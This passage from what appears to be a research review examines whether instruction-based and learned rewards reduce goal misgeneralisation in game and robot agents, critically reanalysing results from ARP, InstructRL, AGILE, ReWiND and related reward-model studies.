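The higher number makes the agent's situation resemble one in which the expert still had further to go, so the policy should act more as the expert did there. The number isn't a penalty, and the policy doesn't try to reduce it. Whether this brings the agent back to the coin depends on the recordings. In CoinRun, the expert nearly always ran right, so the recordings show little about what to do when the coin is on the left and the score falls, as in the corridor example. The maze with the yellow line is more promising, because the line was in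 a random place and the expert had to approach it from every direction.

The target also comes from the original recordings when the instruction is new. If images of a blue gem generally score lower against "blue gem" than images of a coin do against "coin", the target will fall too slowly even when the agent does everything right.

### Why a high target need not mean success

Chen and colleagues designed the Decision Transformer for returns that measure how well an episode went, so a high target return corresponds to a good episode. ARP computes the return by adding up the raw scores without a discount. If every score is positive, each extra step raises the total even if it achieves nothing, so a high target may simply correspond to a long episode.

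CLIP scores tend to be positive. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used CLIP to judge captions and never observed a negative cosine similarity; values generally ranged from about 0 to 0.4. They used photographs and a slightly different version of CLIP, but it would be surprising if game images routinely scored below zero.

Suppose a successful run in CoinRun lasts 40 steps with an average score of 0.3 per step, for a return of 12. A run that never finds the coin averages 0.2 per step but lasts for the maximum of 500 steps, so its return is 100. It would match the successful run's return after 60 steps. Dividing both returns by 1,000 doesn't change their order.

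The recordings come from an expert, so most of the long ones are presumably successes, but longer successes still have higher returns when the average score is the same. With an average score of 0.3 per step, a run of 80 steps has a return of 24, twice that of a run of 40 steps, although both end with the coin. The 90% quantile will therefore tend to pick out a long run, probably from a level where the coin took a long time to reach. The target then implies that the coin is far away, which may be wrong in a level where the researchers have moved it closer.

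The target also falls whatever the agent does. If it starts at 24 and the agent wanders around scoring 0.2 per step, the target reaches zero after 120 steps, when the episode may have another 380 to go. In the recordings, a return near zero meant that the expert was about to finish. If the agent keeps going, the target becomes negative, which could never have happened in training if all the scores were positive.

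The return may still be useful to the policy, but more as a rough countdown than as an instruction to succeed. It can help the agent judge how far along it should be, and recent changes in the target still show which images scored well. But raising the target further would not necessarily make the agent try harder to get the coin.

Fine-tuning could remove the problem if it made the scores negative, as they are under VIP's ideal. An expert that starts ten steps from the goal would then score roughly −10, −9 and so on up to −1, for a total of −55. An agent that stayed ten steps away for 500 steps would total −5,000. Shorter successes would have the highest returns, so a high target would correspond to quick success. This depends on the sign of the scores, which the definition of ARP does not fix.

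A discount factor below 1 would also help, and Kim and colleagues note that the method allows one. With γ = 0.9 and constant scores, the successful run of 40 steps has a return of about 3, while the failed run can't exceed 2 however long it lasts. But a coin several dozen steps away would then hardly affect the return at the start.

VIP itself avoids the difficulty by rewarding the change in score from one image to the next. This is potential-based shaping without a discount, so the intermediate scores cancel and the return is the final score minus the first. A run that begins at 0.2 and ends beside the coin at 0.4 has a return of 0.2, while a 500-step run that begins and ends at 0.2 has a return of 0. If runs were labelled with these returns, the agent would meet a high target by finishing at an image that matches the instruction, and the remaining target would measure how far the current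 image falls short of that.

### One image and one condition

Kim and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The first is that the score compares the instruction with only one image at a time, although the policy receives several recent images. For an instruction such as "press the button twice", the image after the second press may look identical to the image after the first, and both would then get the same score. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring short videos instead.

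The second limit is that each of their tasks has a single condition for success, such as reaching an object or lifting a cup. They suggest that large language models might help with more complex tasks. With an instruction such as "collect the key without touching the saw, then open the chest", ARP would have to compress all the conditions into one number. A low score would not show whether the agent had missed the key, touched the saw or gone to the chest too early, and each mistake calls for a different response.

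## How the scored policy performed with moved targets and new instructions

In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested ARP on five video-game tasks and one task for a simulated robot arm. With fine-tuned CLIP, it did better than its baseline on all six. Showing that the method mitigates goal misgeneralisation also requires evidence that the agent pursues the instructed target more often, rather than just navigating better, and that it does so because of the score.

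### The game tests and how to read their scores

Three of the game tests kept the training instruction and changed the scene. The other two also changed the instruction.

| Test | Target in the recordings | Objects in the test levels | Instruction in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the far right | Coin in a random place | Same as in training |
| Maze I | Yellow cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Same as in training |
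| Maze II | Yellow diagonal line in a random place | Red diagonal line, yellow gem | Same as in training ("collect the line") |
| Blue gem | Coin at the far right | Blue gem in a random place | "Collect the blue gem" |
| Maze III | Yellow diagonal line in a random place | Red diagonal line, red straight line, yellow gem | "Collect the red diagonal line" |

The test levels also had layouts and backgrounds new to the agents. The researchers changed the games to produce larger images (256 × 256 pixels), which should make a thin line easier to see than in the shrunken images that Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined.

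The baseline, InstructRL, also learns by copying the expert. At every step it receives the image and an embedding of the instruction. ARP uses the same type of policy network and the same image encoder, M3AE, but receives the return instead of the instruction embedding. Each result is the average of three training runs.

All the game results are expert-normalised scores:

score = agent's success rate ÷ expert's success rate

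To score the agent on the test levels, the researchers trained a separate expert in the test environment, where it could practise on the moved or altered targets. The agent's score is its success rate divided by the expert's, so if the expert solves 66 of 100 mazes and the agent solves 33, the agent scores 50%. This allows for mazes that even a practised agent fails to solve, but it makes the agent's actual success rate hard to see. Training and test scores also have different denominators.

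The actual success rates can be estimated from the published scores. In Maze III, InstructRL scored 21.21% with a standard deviation of 1.52 points, and the two versions of ARP scored 33.33% and 38.38%. If the expert solved 66 of 100 mazes, these averages correspond to 14, 22 and 25⅓ successes per 100 attempts. Three runs with 13, 14 and 15 successes would also give the standard deviation of 1.52 points. Nearly all the test scores fit whole numbers of successes in this way, which suggests 100 attempts per run, although Kim and colleagues mention 1,000 test levels.

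The table applies this to ARP with fine-tuned CLIP. The last two columns are estimates, not published results.

| Test | Training score | Test score | Expert's success in the test | ARP's success in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 90.28% | 72.36% | about 99.5% | about 72% |
| Maze I | 75.47% | 36.13% | about 74% | about 27% |
| Maze II | 64.18% | 40.95% | about 70% | about 29% |

### Moved and altered targets

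InstructRL scored lower than ARP in all three of these tests, though Kim and colleagues report its scores only in a bar chart. ARP with frozen CLIP (CLIP as OpenAI released it) scored between InstructRL and the fine-tuned version, with 63.32% in CoinRun.

InstructRL and ARP performed similarly in the training levels, so ARP's advantage in the tests probably does not come from playing better in general. This is the best argument that the score affected what the agents pursued.

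The size of the effect depends on how many coins an agent collects by accident. Kim and colleagues do not report this, but *CoinRun*, the paper from the company Aligned AI, gives a rough figure. Its simplest agent, which chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right, collected a randomly placed coin in 55.5% of levels. An agent trained in the usual way, with the coin always at the far right, collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. The paper attributes the small difference to better survival, since the trained agent ran past coins and then kept jumping against the far wall. Episodes in that study lasted up to 1,000 steps rather than 500, and the agents learned by reinforcement learning, so the figures may not transfer exactly.

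Suppose an agent that ignores the coin would still collect it in 56 of 100 levels and miss it in 44. On that assumption, ARP with frozen CLIP collected about 7 of the 44 missed coins, and ARP with fine-tuned CLIP collected about 16. It seems fair to say that ARP mitigates goal misgeneralisation but does not prevent it.

ARP with fine-tuned CLIP missed the coin in about 28 of 100 test levels. It also failed in roughly 10% of training levels, so some of the 28 misses were probably deaths or timeouts. In others, the agent may have pursued the wrong goal and run to the far wall. Kim and colleagues describe InstructRL as mistaking the end of the level for its goal, but they report no counts of where either agent ended up. Counting deaths and stuck agents separately, as Langosco and colleagues did, would show whether ARP made the agent pursue the wrong goal less often or only reduced accidents.

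The maze results are harder to interpret. In Maze II, the agent could go to the red line or the yellow gem. An agent that always reached one of them, choosing at random, would succeed half the time. ARP's actual success rate cannot have been above 40.95%, because no expert solves more than 100% of mazes, and it was probably about 29%. In the other cases, the agent may have gone to the gem or reached nothing. Since it also struggled with many training mazes, a fair number of its failures must have been capability failures. ARP evidently reached the line more often than InstructRL did, but it is unclear whether it preferred the line to the gem.

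### Does the agent act on the score?

Kim and colleagues tested whether the agent uses the score by removing the part of the training loss that makes the network predict the return. Everything else stayed the same, and the policy still received the return as an input.

| Network also predicts the return | CLIP | Training levels | Coin moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Frozen | 90.28% | 56.32% |
| No | Fine-tuned | 92.01% | 56.28% |
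| Yes | Frozen | 89.58% | 63.32% |
| Yes | Fine-tuned | 90.28% | 72.36% |

Without the prediction loss, improving the score made no difference, and the agent did about as well as Aligned AI's random right-moving agent. The policy received the instruction score at every step but apparently didn't use it. This is the paper's clearest evidence that an adaptive reward is not enough by itself; something in training also has to make the network use it.

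A small weight on the prediction loss worked about as well as a large one. Across weights from 0.001 to 1, the fine-tuned version's score with the coin moved stayed between 71.69% and 73.37%. With frozen CLIP, it stayed between 61.64% and 63.32%, although individual runs differed a lot.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the prediction loss makes the policy aware of the return and so able to follow it. Another possible explanation is that learning to predict the return during training makes the network represent the coin more clearly, so the agent approaches it more often even if the score it receives in the test has no influence on its actions. In that case, ARP would still be useful, but not because it conditions its actions on the return.

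In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the instruction with an irrelevant sentence about where the NeurIPS 2023 conference would take place, and trained ARP on scores computed against that sentence. Performance fell significantly in both training and test levels in all three games. So the content of the sentence matters, and bad scores can hurt performance even in levels where copying the expert from images should be enough.

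However, these agents had trained on the irrelevant scores, so the result does not separate the two explanations either. An irrelevant sentence would undermine both what the agent learns about perception in training and the guidance it gets from the score in the test. One could separate the explanations by training an agent normally and then, only in the test, giving it scores from the irrelevant sentence or scores recorded in another level. A fall in its success with the moved coin from 72% to about 56% would mean that the agent had been acting on the score, while no change would mean that the benefit came from training.

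Better scores led to better results as long as the prediction loss was in place. In CoinRun, fine-tuning CLIP only to recognise the expert's actions gave 67.34%, fine-tuning it only to make the score rise smoothly gave 70.35%, and using both losses gave 72.36%. The 2.01-point gain from adding the action-recognition loss to the smoothness loss is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (3.48 points), so that addition may not have helped.

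The researchers also replaced CLIP with a smaller image-and-text network trained only on the expert recordings. Every coin in those recordings was at the far wall, and the network had no other source for the meaning of the word "coin".

| Test | Training score: fine-tuned CLIP | Training score: no pretraining | Test score: fine-tuned CLIP | Test score: no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 90.28% | 77.08% | 72.36% | 62.48% |
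| Maze I | 75.47% | 18.87% | 36.13% | 32.52% |
| Maze II | 64.18% | 22.51% | 40.95% | 37.62% |

Kim and colleagues take the large drops as proof that pretraining is crucial, which holds for CoinRun and for the training mazes. But in CoinRun with the coin moved, the version without pretraining scored 62.48%, nearly the same as frozen CLIP. Its runs varied by about 5 points, so the match could be chance. It could also mean that the gain from frozen CLIP had little to do with its ability to recognise a coin.

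Test scores in the mazes varied little. In Maze I, an agent that could hardly solve the training mazes scored 32.52% in the test, compared with 36.13% for the best version of ARP. Presumably, randomly placed cheese is often close to the agent's starting point, so even an agent that navigates poorly finds it fairly often. A test score in the thirties is therefore weak evidence that an agent has either the right goal or the skill to reach it.

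Kim and colleagues also compared the networks' internal representations across runs. They took the last ten steps of successful and failed runs from ten CoinRun test levels. For each step in one run, they found the step in another run with the most similar representation, and then the step in the first run most similar to that one. They called the original step consistent if this final match was at most one step away from it.

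For two successful runs in different levels, the share of consistent steps was 22.66% with InstructRL, 24.75% with frozen CLIP and 29.07% with fine-tuned CLIP. The researchers regard the increase as a sign of better-aligned representations, but these percentages are about what chance would produce. With only ten steps, a round trip that ended at a random step would count as consistent 28% of the time.

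Comparing a success with a failure in the same level is more informative. A low percentage is better here because it means the network represents the two runs differently. InstructRL's figure was 35.09% and ARP's was lower, which suggests that ARP's network represents whether the agent is about to reach the coin. The agent may not act on this information, however. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the actor did not act on the critic's estimates.

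### The blue gem

The blue-gem test looks like the strongest evidence on unseen instructions, because both the words and the object were new to the policy. InstructRL scored 63.99%, ARP with frozen CLIP 77.05%, and ARP with fine-tuned CLIP 79.06%. The runs with fine-tuned CLIP had a standard deviation of 6.69 points, so there is no real difference between the two versions of ARP.

It is unclear whether these agents followed the new instruction, because the levels may have contained nothing to collect except the gem. Kim and colleagues describe the gem as taking the coin's place and mention no other collectable object. If there was none, an agent could ignore the instruction, which had changed from "coin" to "blue gem", and still succeed by heading for anything that looked collectable.

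The scores call for caution because ARP with frozen CLIP did much better with an unfamiliar gem and an unfamiliar instruction (77.05%) than with a familiar coin and a familiar instruction (63.32%). With fine-tuned CLIP, it also did better with the gem, but by a smaller margin (79.06% against 72.36%). An agent is unlikely to understand a new instruction better than the one it trained with. The gem may have been easier to see, easier to hit by accident, or easier for CLIP to distinguish from the background. Any of these would raise the score without the agent following the instruction more closely. It would help to know how often Aligned AI's random agent, or any other agent that ignores the target, picks up the gem.

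ARP still led InstructRL by 13 points or more in these levels, so it was better at reaching a new object. To test whether this depended on the instruction, the researchers could have run the same levels with the old one. An agent that collected just as many gems when told to collect the coin would not be distinguishing between the two instructions. A better design would put a coin and a gem in each level, ask for the coin in half the episodes and the gem in the other half, and record which the agent reached first. Fang and colleagues used a similar design for robots in LIBERO-CF.

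### Three objects in a maze

Maze III does have competing objects. The agents had learned to collect a yellow diagonal line and now had to find a red one in a maze that also contained a red straight line and a yellow gem.

| Policy | Score | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructRL | 21.21% | about 14% |
| ARP, frozen CLIP | 33.33% | about 22% |
| ARP, fine-tuned CLIP | 38.38% | about 25% |

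An agent that always reached an object but chose which one at random would have a success rate of one third. The published score for ARP with fine-tuned CLIP is slightly above that, but it is measured relative to the expert, so it doesn't show that the policy did better than chance. If the expert solved 66% of the mazes, the random agent would score about 50%, well above all three policies.

This does not prove that ARP chose badly, because the agents did not always reach an object. If an agent reaches an object in a share q of the mazes and chooses at random, its success rate is q/3. An agent with a 25% success rate is therefore choosing better than chance if it reaches an object in fewer than about 76% of mazes, and worse if it reaches one in more. ARP's training score of 64.18% suggests that it often failed to reach even a single target, though three objects are easier to run into than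 one. The chance level is also higher if touching a wrong object doesn't end the episode, because an agent that wanders from one object to the next will eventually touch the right one.

InstructRL and ARP could both have chosen objects at random and still produced the whole gap between their scores, if InstructRL reached an object in 42% of mazes and ARP in 76%. This seems unlikely, since their training scores were similar. It is more plausible that ARP chose the red diagonal line more often than InstructRL did, but counting which object each agent reached first would have settled this.

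Even a clear preference for the red diagonal line would not show that the agent was following the new instruction. Every line in the recordings was diagonal, so an agent that had learned to look for diagonal lines of any colour would ignore the gem and the straight line and solve Maze III without any text. Here too, the natural check would be to change the instruction in the same mazes. If the agent went to the gem when asked for the gem, and to the straight line when asked for that, only the instruction could explain the change.

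The training data is also in some doubt. According to the paper, the agents learned from the yellow-line recordings of Maze II, but the documentation that Kim and colleagues released with their code lists the training environment for Maze III as one with a red line and a yellow gem. If that entry were correct, the agents would already have seen red lines in training. It is probably a mistake, because the documentation also offers a single set of recordings for both mazes, which agrees with the paper.

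### The robot and the cup

In the demonstrations of the RLBench task, the red cup stood somewhere in a region covering 80% of the table, and in the tests it stood in the remaining 20%. Kim and colleagues trained each method four times, with different random seeds, and measured success over 500 episodes.

The baseline was MV-MWM, which also uses a world model but takes no text. Both methods learned to represent images from two cameras, one in front of the robot and one on its wrist, and then controlled the arm using the front camera alone. ARP with fine-tuned CLIP raised success in the unfamiliar part of the table from 20.37% to 50.93%. With frozen CLIP, ARP did no better than MV-MWM in either part of the table. The researchers suspect that grasping a cup requires finer control than a video game does.

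This is the largest relative gain in the paper, but it is weak evidence about goal misgeneralisation. For the coin, the researchers had a specific proxy in mind and a way to tell it apart from the intended goal, but they name no such proxy for the cup. The arm may have reached for places where cups used to be, like the VLAs that Zhang and colleagues tested, or it may have moved to the cup and failed to grasp it. The first might be goal misgeneralisation and the second would be a capability failure, but both count as failed episodes.

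The task also doesn't test whether the robot follows instructions. There was one cup and one sentence, and MV-MWM wasn't given the sentence. Fine-tuning trained CLIP to infer the arm's movements from consecutive images, so the resulting score may have given the policy useful information about the gripper's position. That would explain why only fine-tuned CLIP helped. Repeating the task with the irrelevant conference sentence would have tested this, but Kim and colleagues used that sentence only in the games.

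### What the comparison with InstructRL leaves open

Kim and colleagues attribute ARP's advantage over InstructRL to a signal that changes at every step, but the two methods also get their knowledge of language from different models. InstructRL takes its text embedding from M3AE, while ARP keeps M3AE for images and adds CLIP, which learned from captions. ARP might do better because it uses a second pretrained model, even if the form of the signal made no difference.

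ARP also has the prediction loss, which InstructRL lacks because it has no return to predict. In CoinRun, this loss accounted for the whole difference between 56% and 63%, or 72% with fine-tuning. The fairest baseline would be a policy that receives CLIP's text and image embeddings and learns to predict the instruction score, but never receives the score as input. If this policy matched ARP, the adaptive reward would be unnecessary after training.

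A comparison using goal images gives some support to the researchers' explanation. They gave one version of InstructRL a picture of the goal at every step instead of text. They gave a version of the return-conditioned policy a reward based on CLIP's measure of how close the current image was to that picture. The policy with the reward did better in all three games. Turning a goal into a per-step score therefore seems to help with pictures as well as text, although again only the return-conditioned policy had access to CLIP.

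ARP with frozen CLIP and a text instruction did about as well as the policy with the picture-based reward, and better than InstructRL with a picture. This is a practical advantage, because a picture of the goal has to come from the test level, and someone who needs a robot to find an object may not have a picture of it already found. The result is also somewhat puzzling, because a picture of the goal contains much more information than "collect the coin", and a policy that made good use of its reward would presumably benefit from the extra information.

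InstructRL was also at a disadvantage because it trained on only one instruction per game, which gave it no training signal to use the text. The comparison shows that ARP generalises better than a text-conditioned policy under these conditions, but not how it would compare with a policy trained on many instructions, or on recordings in which the target's position varied.

That second alternative matters because Kim and colleagues presented an earlier version of the method, the Multimodal Reward Decision Transformer, as a substitute for diverse demonstrations, which can be unavailable or expensive to collect. The published experiments do not measure how many demonstrations the score replaces. To find out, one could add recordings with the coin in other places to InstructRL's training data, a few at a time, until InstructRL matched ARP's 72%. If five extra recordings were enough, most people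 would rather make those than fine-tune CLIP.

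## Training on learned rewards for instructions not seen before

ARP's policy stays fixed in a new level, and only its inputs change. The alternative is to keep training the policy there on a reward model's scores. This is worth doing only if the reward model generalises to the new setting better than the policy does, which is uncertain because both are often trained on the same demonstrations.

### Recognising the goal and finding the way to it

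Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) argued in *From Language to Goals* that a learned reward should generalise better than a learned policy. If a household robot is told to go to the fruit bowl, a suitable reward is little more than a fruit-bowl detector, which works the same way in every house. A policy has to turn the same command into a different route in each house, so it fails if either its understanding of the command or its route planning doesn't generalise.

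The argument assumes that the reward model detects fruit bowls. If the bowl had always been in the kitchen during training, a model that detected kitchens would have fitted the data just as well, and practice in a new house would train the robot to go to the kitchen. Fu and colleagues varied the positions of objects from house to house, which makes this error less likely.

They inferred the reward from demonstrations, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

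1. Compute the best policy under the current reward.
2. Compare how often this policy and the expert take each action in each place.
3. Raise the reward for actions the expert takes more often, and lower it for actions the computed policy takes more often.

If the computed policy heads for the kitchen while the expert heads for the bedroom, training raises the reward for views of the bedroom and lowers it for views of the kitchen. Computing the policy requires a complete map of each training house. Once trained, the reward model takes only the agent's view, its action and the instruction as input.

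The test used simulated houses divided into grids, with commands such as "go to the cup" and "move the cup to the bed". It included 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts. The reward model trained on 1,004 tasks, with 10 demonstrations each. Another 236 tasks combined familiar objects and places in new ways in the training houses, and 173 took place in new houses. For comparison, the researchers trained a policy to copy the optimal actions, using nearly the same network. They also trained a second reward model directly on the true reward values, to see how well a reward could do with ideal supervision.

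| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Reward from demonstrations, exact planner | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward from true values, exact planner | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |
| Reward from demonstrations, trial and error | 8.0% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Reward from demonstrations, trial and error with shaping | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.9% |
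| Reward from true values, trial and error | 7.5% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| Reward from true values, trial and error with shaping | 54.7% | 58.9% | 57.5% |

With an exact planner, the reward learned from demonstrations kept just over half of its training success in new houses, while the cloned policy kept about a fifth. On tasks that required moving an object to the right place in a new house, the learned reward led to success 32.1% of the time, while the cloned policy never succeeded.

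However, this comparison favours the reward. The planner had a full map of each test house and computed the best route, whereas the cloned policy had to act on what it could see. Recognising objects was also easier than the fruit-bowl example suggests, because the images came with labels for 61 classes and neither network had to learn what a fruit bowl looks like.

Without the map, the agent had to learn each task by trial and error, and the learned reward lost its advantage. It gave 8.0% success in new houses, about the same as cloning. Part of the problem was exploration, since an agent acting at random almost never reached the goal. Even the reward trained on true values gave only 9.2%. Adding potential-based shaping raised that figure to 57.5%, but the potential was the best return obtainable from each position, which also takes a map to compute.

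The same shaping raised the success rate with the reward learned from demonstrations to only 14.9%. Fu and colleagues suspect that this reward was noisy, with small increases in irrelevant places. A planner that takes into account the large reward at the goal can ignore these increases, but an agent that has never reached the goal may follow them.

The trial-and-error results support the premise in one respect. The agent learned each task from scratch, so only the reward had to generalise, and success was no lower in new houses than in training houses. The reward therefore seems to have generalised to the new houses, although it was hard to learn from.

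### A reward model that judges whether the task is done

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) made much the same argument in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*. A reward model learns what an instruction requires and a policy learns how to achieve it, and they expected what the reward model learns to generalise better. Their system, AGILE, trains the two together. The reward model's positive examples are instructions paired with states that satisfy them, and its negative examples are states from the agent's own attempts. At each step, the agent receives 1 if the reward model gives a probability above 0.5 that the instruction is satisfied, and 0 otherwise. This reward changes as the reward model trains, but it does not measure partial progress.

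As the agent improves, more of its attempts succeed, but the training procedure still labels them as failures. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore ranked the agent's states by score and used only the bottom 25% as negative examples.

AGILE was tested in a small grid world where the agent moves coloured blocks, with 990 instructions such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. It succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, nearly matching the best agent trained on the true reward (99.9%). But it needed more than 100,000 examples of finished states for its best results, and with 8,000 it reached only 60%.

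In one test, the researchers kept 10% of the instructions out of training, and the agent did as well on these as on the others. This is good evidence that the agent could follow new combinations of familiar words, but not that the reward generalised better than the policy, because the policy handled the new instructions without further training.

To separate the two, the researchers ran another test in which they made all red squares immovable. Almost all the instructions were still achievable, though sometimes by a different method. Success on instructions involving a red square fell from 98% to 52%. The researchers then froze the reward model and trained the policy further on its scores, which raised success to 69.3% and recovered about 17 of the 46 points lost.

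This is close to an ideal case for the argument, because the change affected only how the agent could carry out the instruction. A red circle above a blue square looks the same whichever block the agent moved. The drop in success was probably a capability failure, since the agent had learned to move blocks that would no longer move, and there is no sign that it was pursuing a different goal.

AGILE did much worse when Fu and colleagues tested it in their house environments. It succeeded in 18.0% of training tasks and 15.1% of tasks in new houses, and never completed a task that involved moving an object. The researchers found it difficult to learn a reward while the policy was still learning by trial and error.

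### Scoring progress from a few demonstrations

An agent that rarely reaches its goal needs a reward that rises as it makes progress. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to estimate how much of a task a robot has completed. The model takes the instruction and the video so far, and gives a score from 0 to 1 at each frame.

For a successful demonstration with T frames, the target score at frame t is t/T. When a video does not match the instruction, the target is 0 throughout. But a model trained only on these examples may learn that scores always rise when a robot attempts the right task, even if the attempt is failing. The researchers therefore created artificial failures by playing parts of successful videos backwards. If a robot picks up a cup and the video then reverses, it looks as if the robot dropped the cup.

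For example, a ten-frame demonstration has target scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Suppose the training procedure stops it at frame 6 and rewinds three frames. The new video shows frames 1 to 6, then 5, 4 and 3. Its targets rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which trains the model to lower its score when the robot loses progress.

The demonstrations came from Meta-World, a simulated robot-arm benchmark with tasks such as opening a drawer. They covered 20 training tasks, with five demonstrations each. The researchers added about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot data, and used a language model to reword the Meta-World instructions.

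They then tested the reward model on 17 other Meta-World tasks, measuring whether its scores rose steadily through successful videos and whether it ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in the right order. On both measures, 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Reward model | Scores rise in successful videos | Attempts in the right order |
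|---|---|---|
| LIV | −0.04 | −0.32 |
| LIV, fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Video-Language Critic (VLC) | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| ReWiND without Open X-Embodiment | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| ReWiND without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |

VLC learned to give later frames higher scores, using the same demonstrations. Its scores rose during successful videos of new tasks, but it tended to rank failed attempts above successful ones. A score that tracks an expert's progress may therefore be a poor guide for an agent that is still making mistakes. LIV, which shares part of its training loss with ARP, gave scores unrelated to progress until the researchers fine-tuned it.

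The reward model receives a marker for the first frame but no numbers for the others, so that it can't estimate progress by counting frames. Numbering every frame led to the same trade-off, with scores that fitted successful videos of new tasks slightly better (0.85) but ranked attempts less well (0.71).

### Practising the new task

ReWiND's policy takes the instruction as an input. It first learns from the demonstrations, which the reward model has scored, and then practises the new task. During practice, the reward at each step is:

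reward = progress score + bonus if the task is complete

In simulation, the success bonus was 200 and an episode lasted at most 128 steps, so the bonus outweighed all the progress scores an agent could collect. Training on a new task therefore still requires something other than the learned reward to detect success. In the real-robot experiments, a person did this.

But the bonus was not enough by itself. Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested policies on eight of the new Meta-World tasks, with three 100,000-step training runs per task. Policies trained with a dense reward reached 79% success with ReWiND and about 40% with VLC. Policies that received only the bonus stayed near zero and did worse than policies that hadn't practised at all.

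The 79% is an average of the middle half of the results, so up to a quarter of the runs could have failed completely without lowering it. The researchers also chose tasks on which the policy behaved reasonably before practice, and most were similar to training tasks. For instance, the agent had learned to open a window and unlock a door, and now had to close the window and lock the door.

On a pair of inexpensive real robot arms, an hour of practice per task raised average success across five tasks from 12% to 68%, compared with a rise from 8% to 10% with VLC's rewards. But two of the tasks, folding a towel and separating two cups, were familiar. Two others, opening a red bin and putting an orange cup on a red plate, used instructions from the training list and were new only because of clutter or a more distant plate. Only "put the fruit-colored object in the box" had new wording, and the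 training tasks included putting a banana and an orange cup in the box. The results are therefore better evidence of adapting to new scenes than of following new instructions.

An hour of practice was about 50,000 steps, or at least 200 attempts, and a person had to reset the scene and judge success. The policy had learned each training task from only 10 demonstrations. None of the baselines received demonstrations of the new task, so it is unclear whether an hour of supervised practice works better than a few minutes of recording demonstrations.

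The 12% success rate comes from a policy that trained on dense, language-based rewards and then had to follow instructions without further practice. Poor motor skills may explain much of this result, since two of the tasks were familiar, but dense rewards during training clearly did not make this frozen agent reliable. Practice changes the agent's parameters, so its better performance afterwards doesn't show that the old parameters would have kept it on task.

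### When the policy is confident in the wrong task

Zhang, Luo and colleagues report that practice with ReWiND did not help policies that confidently performed the wrong task. This is the result most relevant to goal misgeneralisation, but they give no success rates for these cases.

They suggest two reasons. Unlearning a bad habit takes a long time, and their training method on the real robot deliberately kept the policy close to its starting point. It maximised:

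expected return − α · KL(new policy ‖ pretrained policy)

The KL term measures how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the pretrained policy, and α sets how heavily that difference is penalised. If the pretrained policy almost always reaches for the wrong cup, reaching for the right one incurs a large penalty, even when the reward model scores that action correctly.

The penalty preserved the policy's harmful habits along with its useful ones, but removing it would cause other problems. With the more usual approach of encouraging varied actions, the arms moved almost at random and could have hit the table. With a smaller α, the policy sometimes learned to push a cup along with the arm instead of picking it up. The researchers therefore set α to 10 for tasks that did not involve grasping solid objects and 20 for those that did.

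A CoinRun agent that has learned to run to the far wall is likely to be confident in this way. The other experiments on practice did not test such an agent. In Fu and colleagues' trial-and-error tests, the agent started from scratch, so it had no earlier goal to give up. Bahdanau and colleagues' agent apparently had the right goal and needed a new way to reach it. Practice on a learned reward might still correct a wrong goal if the agent had more time and was tied less closely to its old policy, but these studies provide little evidence that it does.

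### Newer reward models outside their training tasks

Two reward models from 2026 provide further evidence on how well the reward itself generalises. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to rank camera images by their true reward in 24 tasks, mostly from Meta-World. They held out one task, closing a drawer, but trained the model on opening a drawer and on opening and closing doors and windows.

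The model performed about the same with new wording but much worse on the new task. Its accuracy at picking which of two states had the higher true reward fell from 93% on the training tasks to 51% on the new one. Kendall's tau, which measures how well the predicted order of states within an attempt matches the true order (1 is identical, −1 reversed), fell from 0.82 to 0.47 overall and from 0.94 to 0.72 on expert attempts alone.

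Krack and colleagues attribute the decline to the true reward for closing the drawer, which is mostly all or nothing. That reward stays near zero in random attempts while the model's scores vary, which could explain the lower tau. It is a less convincing explanation for the 51%, because that measure leaves out pairs of states with nearly equal true rewards, and the model still did barely better than chance on the rest.

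The result for expert attempts is more encouraging, because a model that ignored the instruction and scored closing the drawer as opening it should have produced roughly the reverse order. However, the researchers did not train a policy on the new task. Their reinforcement-learning tests covered only eight tasks, all from the reward model's training data.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, scored movements instead of states. Their model learned from recordings of people and robots doing tasks successfully. Given recent images and an instruction, it predicts how an internal representation of the image should change over the next half second. The score compares the predicted change with the actual one:

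score = direction × size − 0.3 · (1 − size)

"Direction" is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. "Size" is 1 when the changes are equally large and falls towards 0 as their sizes diverge. A movement in exactly the predicted direction but half as large as predicted has a size term of 0.5, so it scores 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. A movement of the predicted size in the opposite direction scores −1.

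These scores depended partly on the instruction. Successful clips scored lower when the researchers paired them with the wrong instruction. In a set of 400 real-robot recordings, the model scored a successful attempt above a failed one about 95% of the time with the instruction and 80% of the time without it. Chance would be 50%, so much of the model's ability to detect failure did not depend on knowing the task.

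The researchers also trained policies from scratch on the frozen model's scores for two LIBERO tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. The policies received no success bonus and no text, so the instruction affected them only through the reward. They reached nearly full success on both tasks within 300,000 steps. This is stronger evidence than ReWiND's that a learned reward can teach a task by itself, though it covers only two tasks.

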